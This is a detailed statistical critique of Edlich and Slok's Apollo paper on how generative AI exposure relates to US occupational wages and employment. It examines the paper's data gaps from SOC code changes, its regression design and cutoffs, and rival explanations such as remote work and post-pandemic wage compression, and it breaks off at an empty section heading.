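The 2018 revision of the SOC codes split, merged or renumbered many occupations. Because each OEWS estimate pools three years of responses, the Bureau of Labor Statistics needed three years to switch to the new codes. The May 2019 and May 2020 estimates mix old and new codes, according to the bureau's *Implementing the 2018 SOC in the OEWS program*, and the May 2021 estimates are the first to use only the new ones. In the 2019 and 2020 estimates, the bureau published some occupations only in combination, such as database architects with database administrators.

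Edlich and Slok matched their data by six-digit code and do not describe translating old codes into new ones. The number of observations suggests that they did not translate them. A complete set of 321 occupations over eleven years would have 3,531 observations, but they report 3,296, or 235 fewer.

Code changes account for nearly all of the 235 missing observations. The appendix lists 57 sales and office occupations, none of which changed code. Eleven years of data for each makes 627 observations, the number reported for that group. The appendix also lists 23 service occupations, including some with scores near zero, such as childcare workers and restaurant cooks. Twenty of them have the same code in all eleven years, one has data under its code for nine years, and two have data for only five. That makes 239 observations, which also matches the number reported.

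Five of the 11 high-exposure occupations are affected.

| High-exposure occupation | Years with data under its current code | Years before 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives, data entry keyers, market research analysts, medical transcriptionists, nontechnical wholesale and manufacturing sales representatives, statistical assistants | 2015–2025 | 8 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 2015–2018 and 2021–2025 | 6 |
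| Computer programmers | 2019–2025 | 4 |
| Database architects, software testers, medical records specialists | 2021–2025 | 2 |

Only the code changed for computer programmers, from 15-1131 to 15-1251, according to O*NET's list of code changes. Their pay from 2015 to 2018 is in the federal files under the old code, and one line translating the old code to the new one would have recovered it. Earlier pay for database architects, software testers and medical records specialists is harder to recover, because the bureau published no separate figures for them before May 2021. Financial and investment analysts kept the code of the older "financial analysts" category, but the revision redrew the categories around it, so the figures before and after the gap may not cover quite the same people.

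The missing years don't bias the result by themselves, but they leave three of the 11 occupations with only the May 2021 and May 2022 estimates of pay from before ChatGPT. The bureau changed its methods in those estimates, and pandemic response rates affected the May 2021 estimates.

Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, also use OEWS, but they convert the old and new codes to a common system before assigning exposure scores. They merge occupations where they could not otherwise reconcile the two systems.

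### The regression

Edlich and Slok estimate the wage effect with this equation:

log(real wageᵢₜ) = α + β (Postₜ × Exposureᵢ) + γᵢ + δₜ + εᵢₜ

The subscript i stands for an occupation and t for a year. The other symbols mean the following:

- α is a constant, the starting level from which the other terms depart.
- Post is 1 in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and 0 in the eight years before.
- Exposure is 1 for the 11 high-exposure occupations and 0 for the rest. Multiplied together, Post and Exposure give 1 only for a high-exposure occupation from 2023 on.
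- β is the quantity of interest, the extra change in pay in high-exposure occupations from 2023 on.
- γ is the occupation effect, one number for each occupation, which captures whatever is permanently different about its pay.
- δ is the year effect, one number for each year, which captures whatever moved pay in all occupations alike.
- ε is the error, the part of an occupation's pay in a given year that the other terms leave unexplained.

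Economists call γ and δ fixed effects. The equation for employment is the same, with the log of the number of employees on the left.

With two occupations, the calculation needs no software. The figures below are invented.

| | Average real wage, 2015–2022 | Average real wage, 2023–2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-exposure occupation | $40,000 | $40,800 | +2% |
| Other occupation | $30,000 | $32,400 | +8% |

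The first occupation initially pays a third more than the second, and the occupation effects absorb that difference. Pay in the second occupation rises 8%, which the year effects treat as the rise that every occupation would otherwise have had. On that basis, pay in the high-exposure occupation should have reached $43,200, but it reached $40,800, which is 5.6% less. In logs, the changes are 0.020 and 0.077, so β = 0.020 − 0.077 = −0.057. Pay in the exposed occupation still rose, so a negative β does not mean that anyone's pay fell.

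β is in log units, which are close to percentages when they are small. The paper's estimate of −0.0667, which Edlich and Slok give as 6.7%, is strictly a gap of about 6.5%.

Edlich and Slok would have found the same β without adjusting wages for inflation. The adjustment divides every occupation's wage in a given year by the same price index, and the year effect removes anything that is the same for every occupation in a year. The rise in prices after 2021 therefore can't explain the gap directly, though it could matter if some occupations won raises to make up for it sooner than others.

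### Would pay otherwise have moved in parallel?

β measures the effect of AI only if the two groups' pay would have changed at the same rate without AI. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. It allows the groups to start from very different levels of pay.

A slow drift in relative pay is enough to violate the assumption. Suppose that pay in high-exposure occupations had been growing one percentage point a year more slowly than elsewhere since 2015, perhaps because older software was already doing some clerical work, and that ChatGPT changed nothing. For an occupation with data in all eleven years, the midpoint of the "before" period is halfway between 2018 and 2019, five and a half years before the midpoint of the "after" period in 2024. The occupation would fall behind by about 5.5% in that time, which would appear in the regression as an effect of AI. A drift of 1.2 points a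 year would reproduce the whole 6.7%.

The standard check is an event study. The researcher estimates a separate gap for each year, measured against a base year just before the event, instead of using one "after" period. If the trends were parallel, the gaps for the earlier years should be close to zero. If AI lowered pay, the gaps should appear after the event and grow as more companies adopt AI.

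Edlich and Slok include an event-study chart for wages and another for employment in their appendix. They don't discuss either chart in the text, give the yearly estimates in a table or report a statistical test of the years before 2023. The omission is odd because they call their result "causal evidence", and the case for that depends on those years.

The code change also limits what such a chart can show. If the data have the gaps described above, the yearly estimates for 2015 to 2018 cover only seven of the 11 high-exposure occupations, namely financial analysts plus the six with complete records. The estimates for 2019 and 2020 also cover seven, with computer programmers replacing financial analysts. All 11 are present only from 2021 on. A flat line up to 2022 would be reassuring about customer service representatives and data entry keyers, but it would provide no evidence about earlier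 pay trends for database architects or software testers.

### Eleven occupations, counted equally

Zipperer's objection to the sample size applies most strongly here, because the group has only 11 occupations. Still, chance alone would probably not produce a gap of 6.7%. Between 2022 and 2024, the standard deviation of the real wage change across all 321 occupations was about 6 percentage points, so the average of 11 randomly chosen occupations would typically differ from the overall average by about 1.8 points. Edlich and Slok report the same standard error for their wage estimate.

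But most of the 11 occupations fall into a few related groups. Three are computing jobs (programmers, database architects and software testers), three are clerical jobs (customer service representatives, data entry keyers and statistical assistants), and two involve medical records or transcription. A slump in technology hiring would probably hold back pay in all three computing jobs. Edlich and Slok cluster their standard errors by occupation, which allows an occupation's errors to be related from year to year but treats different occupations as independent. If the same shock affects several occupations, there are in effect fewer than 11 separate cases, and the true uncertainty is larger than reported. Clustered standard errors also tend to be too small when only a few clusters belong to the exposed group, even if those clusters are independent.

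It would have helped to test how often a gap of 6.7% appears by chance, but Edlich and Slok report no such test. A simple version would draw 11 occupations at random, treat them as the exposed ones, run the regression, and repeat this thousands of times. To allow for shared shocks, each draw could include the same number of computing, clerical and medical jobs as the real list.

The regression also gives each occupation the same weight, although customer service representatives are 1.73% of US workers and statistical assistants are 0.02%. For these 11 occupations, the real wage changes between 2022 and 2024 listed in the paper's appendix average a fall of 0.9% with equal weights, but a rise of 0.8% when weighted by the number of workers. The weighted average is higher because nearly half of the workers in the group are in customer service, where pay rose 2.6%.

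Weighting occupations equally is defensible in a study of how occupations respond to AI, since a few very large occupations would otherwise dominate the result. It is harder to defend when Edlich and Slok apply the estimate to 5.8 million people. A second regression weighted by employment would have shown whether the typical worker in these jobs fell as far behind as the typical occupation.

### Why 2023?

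Edlich and Slok start the "after" period in 2023 because it was the first full year in which the public could use ChatGPT. This is a reasonable date for the technology's arrival, and many studies use a similar one, but it is early for an effect on pay. The May 2023 estimate is for a date less than six months after ChatGPT's release, when few employers can have reorganized work around it, and five of its six survey rounds are older. Even in 2026, Edlich and Slok write that corporate adoption "remains in its early stages."

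If AI has been lowering pay, the effect should be close to zero in 2023 and appear mostly in 2025. Including 2023 would then pull the three-year average toward zero, which would work against the paper's conclusion. But if a large part of the gap was already there in the May 2023 figures, something older than ChatGPT must have caused it. Readers can't tell from β alone which case is true. Edlich and Slok repeat the regression with different exposure thresholds, but they don't report it with a later starting year, or with a false one such as 2019, when AI should have had no effect.

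### Remote work and interest rates

ChatGPT was released during other large changes in office work. Azar and colleagues single out two recent objections to studies built around its release. Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that the occupations most exposed to AI are often also the best suited to remote work. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue that industries and firms differ in how strongly they react to economic changes such as higher interest rates.

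Remote work could affect the comparison. Someone who can work from home may accept a smaller raise in exchange, and an employer who no longer needs staff near the office can hire where pay is lower. Both would hold back pay in programming and data entry but not in nursing or construction. The timing would also roughly fit, because the survey pools three years of data, which would spread the effects of changes made in 2021 and 2022 over the following estimates.

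Rising interest rates also fit the timing. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and technology companies, which depend on cheap funding to grow, were among those that cut back. Programmers, database architects and software testers would have been affected even without chatbots. Slok made a similar argument in his June note on graduate unemployment. The argument is less convincing for medical transcriptionists, whose employers have little in common with software start-ups.

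Edlich and Slok do not name either explanation, but they defend their decision to add no further controls. First, they argue that occupation fixed effects already absorb any characteristic of an occupation that stays the same over the period, such as its educational requirements or industry. Second, AI might itself have altered the characteristics that change over time, so they left those out. Economists call such variables "bad controls." If AI led companies to hire less experienced programmers at lower pay, for instance, adjusting for experience would remove part of the effect the study set out to measure.

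The second argument is sound within its limits, but the first does not address the problem. An occupation's suitability for remote work may be permanent, but its influence on pay can change, and fixed effects remove only a constant influence. Suppose that after 2022, for reasons unrelated to AI, pay in every occupation suited to remote work fell 5% behind pay in the others. If all 11 high-exposure occupations and half of the comparison group were suited to remote work, the regression would show a 2.5% gap that looked like an effect of AI, even with every fixed effect in place.

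A researcher can control for remote work by scoring each occupation's suitability for it before ChatGPT's release, when AI chatbots could not yet have affected the score, and letting the relation between that score and pay differ from year to year. Azar and colleagues do this, and they also compare occupations within the same industry and year to account for interest rates. In their data, the decline in wages remains after both adjustments. Edlich and Slok could have made the second adjustment with the source they were already using, because OEWS publishes national wages by industry as well as by occupation.

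## The main estimates for pay and employment

Edlich and Slok's regression gives one estimate for pay and one for employment, from the same 3,296 observations.

| | Real wage | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate, in log units | −0.0667 | −0.0639 |
| Standard error | 0.0181 | 0.0870 |
| Estimate as a percentage | −6.5% | −6.2% |
| 95% confidence interval | −9.7% to −3.1% | −21% to +11% |

Edlich and Slok report the first two rows, and the other two follow from them. The standard error is roughly how far an estimate tends to miss by chance. By convention, an estimate is statistically significant if it is about two standard errors or more from zero. The wage estimate is 3.7 standard errors from zero, and the employment estimate is 0.7. The confidence interval, which extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, is the range of true effects that would fit the data reasonably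 well if the regression is set up correctly.

The estimates for pay and employment are almost the same size, but the employment estimate is less precise because employment changes varied much more across occupations than pay changes did. Between 2022 and 2024, the number of passenger attendants rose 92%, while the number of door-to-door sales workers fell 47%. Across all 321 occupations, the standard deviation was 13.8 percentage points for employment changes and 6.1 for real wage changes.

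### What the 6.7% measures

The wage estimate compares average pay in 2015–2022 with average pay in 2023–2025. In the later period, pay in high-exposure occupations was on average about 6.5% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with pay in other occupations. A job that would have paid $50,000 paid about $46,800.

The estimate can't show how fast the gap opened. If it opened all at once in 2023 and then stayed the same, pay growth was slower for one year and normal afterwards. If it widened evenly from 2022, the gap was about 3% in 2023 and nearly 10% in 2025.

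Edlich and Slok describe the result as "a 6.7% decline in real wage growth" in the abstract, but write in the results section that wages grew "about 6.7 percentage points slower". Journalists copied both wordings. Axios, Lichtenberg and Fortune (2026) used percentage points. HR Dive reported a "6.7% decline in wage growth", and PYMNTS and The Next Web's *Apollo finds AI is hitting paychecks rather than payrolls* wrote that wages grew 6.7% more slowly.

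Taken literally, these phrases describe very different losses. If real pay in other occupations rose 1% a year for three years, a job that paid $50,000 in 2022 would have had to reach about $51,500 to keep pace.

| Reading of the 6.7% | Pay after three years |
|---|---|
| Pay ends up 6.5% below where it would have been | $48,200 |
| The growth rate is 6.7% smaller, so 3% becomes 2.8% | $51,400 |
| Growth is 6.7 percentage points lower every year | $41,900 |

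The first row is closest to what the regression estimates. The percentage-point wording is acceptable if "growth" means the total change between the two periods, but wage growth is normally quoted per year, so many readers will think of the third row. A shortfall of 6.7 points a year would be very large compared with the 0.4% fall in US real wages and salaries in the year to June 2026, which 凤凰网科技 reported from the official Employment Cost Index. It would have been clearer to write that pay in these occupations "fell about 6.5% behind."

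According to 凤凰网科技, Zipperer told CNBC that AI could widen the gap by raising pay elsewhere. If, for example, AI makes software cheaper to develop, companies may spend the savings in other departments and bid up pay there. The gap would then overstate the loss to programmers, because part of it would come from higher pay for their colleagues.

Axios suggested a similar problem with the building trades, where data center construction has raised demand for electricians and other workers. This probably matters little, because the regression counts every occupation equally. If ten trades had each gained an extra 10%, the average for the 310 comparison occupations would have risen by only about 0.3%.

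### Why "not detected" is not "none"

The employment estimate is compatible with a large loss of jobs, a moderate gain or no change. If it applied to all 5.8 million workers in high-exposure occupations, the central estimate would mean nearly 400,000 fewer jobs. At the ends of the confidence interval, AI could have eliminated about 1.5 million jobs or added about 600,000.

With a standard error this large, an estimated fall in employment would have had to be about 16% or more to be statistically significant. For wages, a fall of about 3.5% would have been enough. Edlich and Slok could therefore have detected a moderate effect on pay but not one of the same size on employment.

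The paper's phrase, "no detectable employment effects", is accurate. In his note announcing the paper, Slok wrote that employment levels in exposed occupations "remain unchanged", which the regression can't establish. By September, he had returned to safer wording in a note Apollo published, "without a significant negative impact on employment". This can still mislead readers who take "significant" to mean "large". Axios summarized the finding as "you get to keep your job, but you'll make less money doing it."

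The claim that companies are holding down pay rather than cutting staff requires evidence that pay fell by more than employment did. It isn't enough for one estimate to be statistically significant and the other not to be. The two estimates differ by 0.3 percentage points. Edlich and Slok don't report a standard error for that difference, but it must be at least 7 points, given the standard errors of the two estimates. The regression therefore provides no evidence that AI affected pay more than jobs.

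Some findings conflict less with the paper than the coverage suggested. PYMNTS, citing Bloomberg, contrasted the paper with Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for 18 AI-exposed occupations, where employment fell 0.2% in the year to May 2025 while total payrolls grew 0.8%. That gap of one percentage point is well inside Edlich and Slok's interval.

### The result at other cutoffs

Edlich and Slok chose a score of 0.5 as the cutoff for high exposure because the consulting firm PwC had used it. They repeated the regressions with cutoffs of 0.4 and 0.6 to check whether the result depended on that choice.

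| Cutoff | Occupations at or above it | Wage estimate (standard error) | Employment estimate (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | about 35 | −1.9% (0.8) | −2.8% (4.5) |
| 0.5 | 11 | −6.7% (1.8) | −6.4% (8.7) |
| 0.6 | 7 | −1.7% (1.4) | −7.2% (8.1) |

The occupation counts come from the list in the paper's appendix. The estimates are in log units, read as percentages. At 0.4, the wage estimate is significant at the 5% level, as Edlich and Slok write, but the stars in their table wrongly mark it as significant at 1%. At 0.6, it is not significant.

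The 6.7% estimate is more than three times as large as either of the other two, 1.9% and 1.7%, although the Apollo paper says it "sits between these estimates". The paper also says it fits a gradient in which stricter definitions pick out harder-hit occupations, but the strictest definition gives the smallest wage effect of the three. The wage estimate has the same sign at every cutoff, which is some reassurance, but its size is not robust.

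The result at 0.4 is consistent with the baseline. If the original 11 occupations were 6.7% behind and the 24 added ones were not behind, the average for all 35 would be about 2%.

The result at 0.6 is much harder to explain. Raising the cutoff removes only four occupations: database architects, financial and investment analysts, software testers and statistical assistants. For the remaining seven to be about 2% behind while all 11 are 6.7% behind, those four would have to be about 15% behind. Their real pay fell by an average of 2.8% between 2022 and 2024, far less than 15%.

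### Was exposure a yes-or-no variable?

A more likely explanation is that the 6.7% is in different units from the other two wage estimates. If exposure enters such a regression as a yes-or-no variable, the coefficient is the gap between the 11 high-exposure occupations and the rest. If it enters as the Anthropic score itself, the coefficient is the gap between an occupation scoring 0 and one scoring 1.

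In their appendix, Edlich and Slok say they used a "binary variable" whose interaction with the later period has a coefficient of −0.0667. The note under their main results also defines high exposure as a score of at least 0.5. But several of their reported numbers don't fit this description.

The breakdown by type of work suggests that the paper used a continuous score rather than a yes-or-no variable. For blue-collar occupations, the paper reports estimates of −0.38 for wages and +2.02 for employment, neither significant. The highest score among these occupations is 0.12, so a yes-or-no variable would be 0 for all of them and could not have produced an estimate. An employment effect of +2.02 in log units would also mean that employment had multiplied by more than seven, which is absurd as a difference between two groups of real occupations. It makes more sense as a noisy slope, estimated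 over scores from 0 to 0.12 and extrapolated to a score of 1.

The breakdown might have used different code from the main regression, but the main results contain a clue of their own. Besides β, Edlich and Slok report a constant with its standard error. Regression software commonly calculates this constant as the average outcome minus β times the average of Post × Exposure. With occupation fixed effects and standard errors clustered by occupation, the constant's standard error is then simply β's standard error multiplied by that same average. A reader can therefore divide one by the other to recover the average:

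- For wages, 0.0009 ÷ 0.0181 = 0.050.
- For employment, 0.0043 ÷ 0.0870 = 0.049.

A yes-or-no variable would equal 1 in only 33 of the 3,296 observations (11 occupations in three years), so its average would be 0.010. The Anthropic score averages 0.171, and about 29% of the observations are from 2023 or later, so Post × score would average 0.050. The reported figures match the average for Post × score almost exactly and differ from the average for a yes-or-no variable by a factor of five.

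If the baseline used the score itself, that would also explain the odd results at other cutoffs, which require a yes-or-no variable. If pay falls behind by 6.7% for each full point of score, the expected gap between occupations above and below a cutoff is 6.7% times the difference in their average scores.

| Cutoff | Average score above | Average score below | Expected wage gap | Reported wage gap |
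|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 3.1% | 6.7% |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 3.4% | 1.7% |

The reported gaps at 0.4 and 0.6 are within about one standard error of what the score would predict. Only the figure at 0.5 does not match that prediction, as would happen if Edlich and Slok had copied it from a regression that used the score. The standard errors are also consistent with this explanation. With a yes-or-no variable, the standard error would normally grow as the exposed group shrinks, so the one at 0.5 should fall between the other two, but it is larger than both for wages and for employment.

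All of this is inferred from published figures, and only checking Edlich and Slok's code could settle it. For example, the evidence from the constant depends on how their software calculates constants. But no reading of the yes-or-no description can explain the blue-collar estimates.

### What changes if the score was used

If Edlich and Slok used the score throughout, the 6.7% is the gap between an occupation that scores 1 and one that scores 0. The highest score in their data is 0.75 and few if any occupations score exactly 0, so the implied effect on real occupations is smaller.

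| | Anthropic score | Implied lag behind an occupation scoring 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 0.75 | 4.9% |
| Average of the 11 high-exposure occupations | 0.63 | 4.1% |
| Information security analysts | 0.49 | 3.2% |
| Software developers | 0.29 | 1.9% |
| Average of all 321 occupations | 0.17 | 1.1% |
| Registered nurses | 0.06 | 0.4% |

The 11 high-exposure occupations would have fallen about 4% behind an occupation with no recorded use of Claude (confidence interval about 2% to 6%), but only about 3% behind the other 310, which have some exposure themselves. The headline comparison between workers in high-exposure occupations and everyone else would then be roughly twice as large as it should be. The employment interval for the 11 would also narrow, to between −14% and +7% relative to an occupation scoring zero, still too wide to rule out substantial job losses.

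On this reading, the regression uses differences among all 321 occupations, so the result would not depend on 11 of them, and Zipperer's objection to the sample size would be much weaker. The exact position of the cutoff would also matter less. But the regression would require an added assumption that pay responds to the score in a straight line, so that going from 0.1 to 0.2 has the same effect as going from 0.6 to 0.7. Edlich and Slok don't test this.

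Azar and colleagues report their wage effect more clearly, as the difference between occupations at the 10th and 90th percentiles of exposure, which are levels found in real occupations. That difference is 4.9% in the federal wage survey. In the Apollo sample, those percentiles are at scores of about 0.02 and 0.41, so the equivalent figure would be about 2.6%. The comparison is loose because the two studies measure exposure differently.

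### Checking against the raw changes

The paper's appendix gives the change in real pay and employment for each occupation between 2022 and 2024, which allows a check without a regression. These are the figures for the 11 high-exposure occupations, in order of score.

| Occupation | Share of US workers | Real wage | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 0.24% | −6.1% | −17.2% |
| Customer service representatives | 1.73% | +2.6% | −5.3% |
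| Data entry keyers | 0.14% | +3.2% | −14.0% |
| Medical records specialists | 0.12% | +2.1% | +0.1% |
| Market research analysts and marketing specialists | 0.33% | +2.1% | +7.8% |
| Medical transcriptionists | 0.03% | −1.5% | −11.5% |
| Sales representatives, wholesale and manufacturing (nontechnical) | 0.70% | −1.3% | −0.5% |
| Database architects | 0.08% | −2.7% | +3.7% |
| Financial and investment analysts | 0.25% | −0.2% | +16.9% |
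| Software testers | 0.05% | −2.9% | +1.7% |
| Statistical assistants | 0.02% | −5.4% | −12.1% |
| Simple average of the 11 | | −0.9% | −2.8% |
| Simple average of all 321 | | +0.4% | +1.5% |

Real pay fell 0.9% on average in the 11 occupations and rose 0.4% across all 321. The gap of 1.3 percentage points is in the direction Edlich and Slok report, but is about a fifth of the 6.7% figure. The employment gap is 4.3 points, more than three times the wage gap. Neither gap is statistically distinguishable from zero, so they don't establish that AI cut jobs instead of pay. Still, the table gives little reason to conclude that employers adjusted pay and left headcount alone.

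The 0.9% fall in pay becomes a rise of about 0.8% when the 11 occupations are weighted by number of workers. Without customer service representatives, the weighted average would be a fall of 0.8%. The four occupations where real pay rose employ 63% of the group's workers. The table of exposed jobs in 凤凰网科技, which relays Business Insider's report, omits those four and lists six occupations, all with falling pay.

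The weighted 0.8% and the unweighted 0.4% aren't comparable, so they don't show that exposed workers did better than others. The appendix doesn't give the sizes of the other 310 occupations, so readers can't weight them the same way from the paper alone. Real pay rose in several very large ones, by 3.0% for registered nurses, 3.1% for cashiers and 3.0% for general office clerks, so a weighted comparison could easily still show high-exposure workers falling behind.

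Nor do the raw changes worsen steadily with exposure.

| Anthropic score | Occupations | Average change in real wage | Average change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 or more | 7 | +0.2% | −5.8% |
| 0.50 to 0.59 | 4 | −2.8% | +2.6% |
| 0.40 to 0.49 | 24 | +0.3% | +4.0% |

In the seven most exposed occupations, pay rose almost as much as the average for all 321, but employment was weak. The top two rows contain so few occupations that much of this could be chance. Still, the pattern is consistent with the small wage estimate at a cutoff of 0.6, and it does not support the gradient that Edlich and Slok describe.

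### Why the raw changes and the regression differ

The regression and the simple averages differ mainly in the years they compare. The simple averages measure the change from 2022 to 2024, whereas the regression compares the average of 2015–2022 with the average of 2023–2025, so it also picks up changes in relative pay before 2022 and in 2025. Weighting can't explain why one gives 6.7% and the other 1.3%, because both count occupations equally. It explains only the difference between the simple and weighted averages for the 11 occupations.

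Both calculations use the same wage survey, so we can roughly estimate what happened in the years that the appendix leaves out. If the yes-or-no description is right, and the 11 occupations had the same relative pay in 2022 as their 2015–2022 average, they would have been 1.3% behind in 2024 and perhaps 0.7% behind in 2023. For the three later years to average 6.7%, they would have to be about 18% behind in 2025. A fall of that size in one year is hard to believe. If the lag instead kept growing at its 2022–2024 pace, about 5 of the 6.7 points would already have appeared in the May 2022 figures, six months before ChatGPT's release.

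Using the score reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The expected gap between the 11 and the rest becomes about 3%, and the 11 would need to be about 7% behind in 2025 if none of the gap predated ChatGPT. At the 2022–2024 pace, a little over half of the gap would have existed by May 2022. These calculations are approximate because several of the 11 lack data for the early years, but they still give reason to suspect that Edlich and Slok's estimate includes changes from before AI chatbots.

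The raw figures are consistent with AI holding down pay. Because the survey pools three years of responses, the May 2024 estimates would show only about half of a sudden fall in relative pay at ChatGPT's release. The average of 11 occupations is also imprecise, so a gap of 1.3 points over two years is compatible with anything from a 5% lag to a 2% gain. But the figures do rule out the average gap in measured pay between these occupations and the rest having widened by close to 6.7% between 2022 and 2024. They also contradict the impression, from headlines about smaller paychecks, that real pay fell for most people in these jobs.

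## Who loses most, and the 28 billion dollar figure

Edlich and Slok also ran both regressions separately for occupations grouped by pay and by type of work. They base their claim that AI has hurt low earners most on these results. The estimates below are in log units, read as percentages, with standard errors in brackets. "Weakly" means significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%.

| Group of occupations | Real wage | Significant? | Employment | Significant? |
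|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-paid quartile | −10.7% (3.1) | yes | +0.2% (16.0) | no |
| Second quartile | −5.7% (4.3) | no | −52.6% (25.4) | yes |
| Third quartile | −4.1% (2.3) | weakly | +7.0% (13.8) | no |
| Highest-paid quartile | −2.8% (2.8) | no | −8.7% (11.6) | no |
| Management and professional | −4.0% (2.1) | weakly | −0.1% (9.3) | no |
| Sales and office | −7.3% (3.4) | yes | −6.1% (19.7) | no |
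| Service | −24.3% (3.6) | yes | −32.1% (11.6) | yes |
| Blue-collar | −38.0% (23.6) | no | +202% (139) | no |

Edlich and Slok probably used the Anthropic score itself. If so, each figure is the gap between an occupation scoring 1 and one scoring 0, and the gaps between real occupations are smaller.

The Apollo paper also divides occupations into three groups by number of workers, but shows those results only in a chart. Small occupations lost 11.3%, one of the two larger groups lost 5.4%, and the other had no significant loss.

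In their text, Edlich and Slok give the loss in the second pay quartile as 5.4%, but their table has 5.7%. The chart marks the 5.4% as significant, which the second quartile's estimate is not, so by elimination it belongs to an occupation size group. They probably copied it into the wrong sentence, and The Next Web repeated it. They also seem to have swapped the figures for the third quartile and for management and professional occupations, but these differ by only 0.1 percentage points. The first error matters more because readers of the text see losses of 10.7%, 5.4% and 4.0% in descending order, with no sign that the middle one could easily be due to chance.

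The estimates shrink with each step up the pay scale, but the difference between the lowest and highest quartiles, 7.9 points with a standard error of about 4.2, falls just short of statistical significance. Edlich and Slok suggest that high earners may be better placed to absorb or benefit from AI. However, the confidence interval for the highest quartile runs from a loss of about 8% to a gain of about 3%, so a sizable loss is also possible for them.

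### The rise in low pay after the pandemic

Edlich and Slok sort occupations into quartiles by average pay in 2015–2022 but don't list the occupations in each quartile. Medical transcriptionists, data entry keyers and customer service representatives are clearly the lowest paid of the high-exposure occupations. They earned between about $42,000 and $47,000 a year in May 2025, according to the latest Bureau of Labor Statistics wage survey, *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). None of the other eight earned less than $55,000. The high-exposure group in the lowest quartile therefore probably consists of those three, and real pay rose in two of them between 2022 and 2024. If those two fell behind other low-paid jobs, pay in the other jobs must have risen more.

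Pay in many low-paid jobs did rise a lot, for reasons unrelated to AI. In *The Unexpected Compression*, Autor, Dube and McGrew (2023) studied the US labor market after the worst of the pandemic, when employers were short of staff. Workers could change employers more easily than before, and those who did got most of the raises. Young workers without a college degree benefited most, often by moving to better-paying firms. Autor and colleagues estimate that wage growth among low earners offset about a third of the previous four decades' growth in inequality, measured by the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of earners.

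The study splits its data at 2023, close to when pay growth for low-paid workers peaked, which complicates its before-and-after comparison. The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland (2026) reports that pay in the lower half of the wage distribution was growing by more than 7% a year in late 2022 and early 2023, before adjusting for inflation. Poleg calculates from CPS records that the median raise in the lowest-paid quarter of workers peaked at 8.0% in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's release.

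The regression can count a pay rise that began before 2023 as a change after it. If pay in restaurants and hotels had risen 8% relative to pay in call centers in 2021, and stayed there, the rise would affect two of the eight "before" years and all three of the "after" years. The regression would attribute three-quarters of it, or about 6%, to the period after ChatGPT. The federal wage survey pools three years of responses, so some of the rise would also appear in the data late, which would increase that share.

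This depends on the gains having lasted. In *The Wage Compression that Persisted*, Dube followed hourly wages through November 2025 and found that workers at the bottom had kept most of their relative gains. The result was stronger when he adjusted for changes in workers' age, education and gender.

The pandemic explanation has a weakness, however. Autor and colleagues show the lowest paid catching up with everyone else, while the regression for the lowest quartile compares low-paid occupations with one another. Customer service representatives should have benefited from the same shortage of workers, so the pandemic can explain the 10.7% only if jobs done in person gained more than low-paid office jobs. The paper's appendix gives some support for this. Between 2022 and 2024, real pay rose 6.8% for hotel desk clerks, 5.1% for restaurant hosts and 3.1% for cashiers, compared with 2.6% for customer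 service representatives. But these figures are also consistent with AI having held back pay in customer service.

Later years should help to separate the two explanations, because the boom in low pay has ended. Dube finds little real wage growth at the bottom in 2025, and Poleg puts the median raise for the lowest-paid quarter of workers at 3.5% in June 2026, below the 4.0% for the highest-paid quarter. (The Chicago Fed shows that a 2023 change in how the CPS caps very high earnings raised measured growth in average pay for top earners.) A gap caused by the pandemic should have stopped widening by about 2025, allowing for the delay in the federal survey, while one caused by AI should have kept widening as more employers adopted the technology. Edlich and Slok could have checked this by estimating the effect in the lowest quartile separately for each year, but they report only one estimate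 for the whole period.

### One occupation behind the service estimate

The 24.3% loss for service workers is the most striking number in the paper. Edlich and Slok note that it comes from only 239 observations, may be sensitive to which high-exposure occupations the group contains, and "should be interpreted with caution." They also give the figure in the abstract, but without this warning.

The warning should have been stronger, because the group contains only one high-exposure occupation, medical transcriptionists, who type up doctors' dictated notes and are classified under the SOC as healthcare support workers. Edlich and Slok mention concierges and police officers as examples of service workers, but those occupations score 0.19 and 0.12, which puts them on the low-exposure side of the comparison. Real pay for police officers rose 3.5% between 2022 and 2024.

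Medical transcriptionists score 0.64, more than three times as much as any other service occupation. The estimate therefore depends mostly on them, whether Edlich and Slok used the score or a yes-or-no variable. A coefficient of −0.243 means they fell about 22% behind if the variable was yes-or-no, and about 14% behind an occupation scoring zero if it was the score. Their real pay actually fell 1.5% between 2022 and 2024, while real pay in the other service occupations rose about 2% on average. Occupational therapy aides, who score 0.07, lost 9.5% over the same two years.

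These federal survey figures for medical transcriptionists, which cover a longer period and are not adjusted for inflation, help show where the rest of the gap may have come from.

| May | Jobs | Average annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 49,530 | $37,310 |
| 2021 | 55,830 | $34,220 |
| 2022 | 48,680 | $37,090 |
| 2023 | 52,420 | $39,090 |
| 2025 | 41,550 | $41,710 |

BLS's *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2021* reported average pay 8% lower than BLS had reported a year earlier, while prices were rising. BLS changed its method of predicting pay for the 2021 estimates, so the fall may not be real. Either way, it came a year and a half before ChatGPT. By 2022 pay had returned only to about its 2020 level in dollars, despite two years of inflation. The regression would count most of a lasting loss of this kind as a change after 2023.

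From May 2022 to May 2025 transcriptionists' pay rose 12%, slightly more than consumer prices, while the number of jobs fell 15%. The paper's largest significant wage loss is in this occupation, but employers seem to have cut jobs and roughly maintained real pay, the opposite of what Edlich and Slok conclude about AI in general. The job figures are noisy, though. They rose 13% to 55,830 in 2021, fell 13% to 48,680 in 2022, and rose again in BLS's *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023*.

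The small standard error on the service estimate does little to rule out such problems, because clustered standard errors are unreliable when so few occupations are exposed. With only one exposed occupation, the regression fits that occupation closely, and the standard error comes out far too small.

### Two falls in employment

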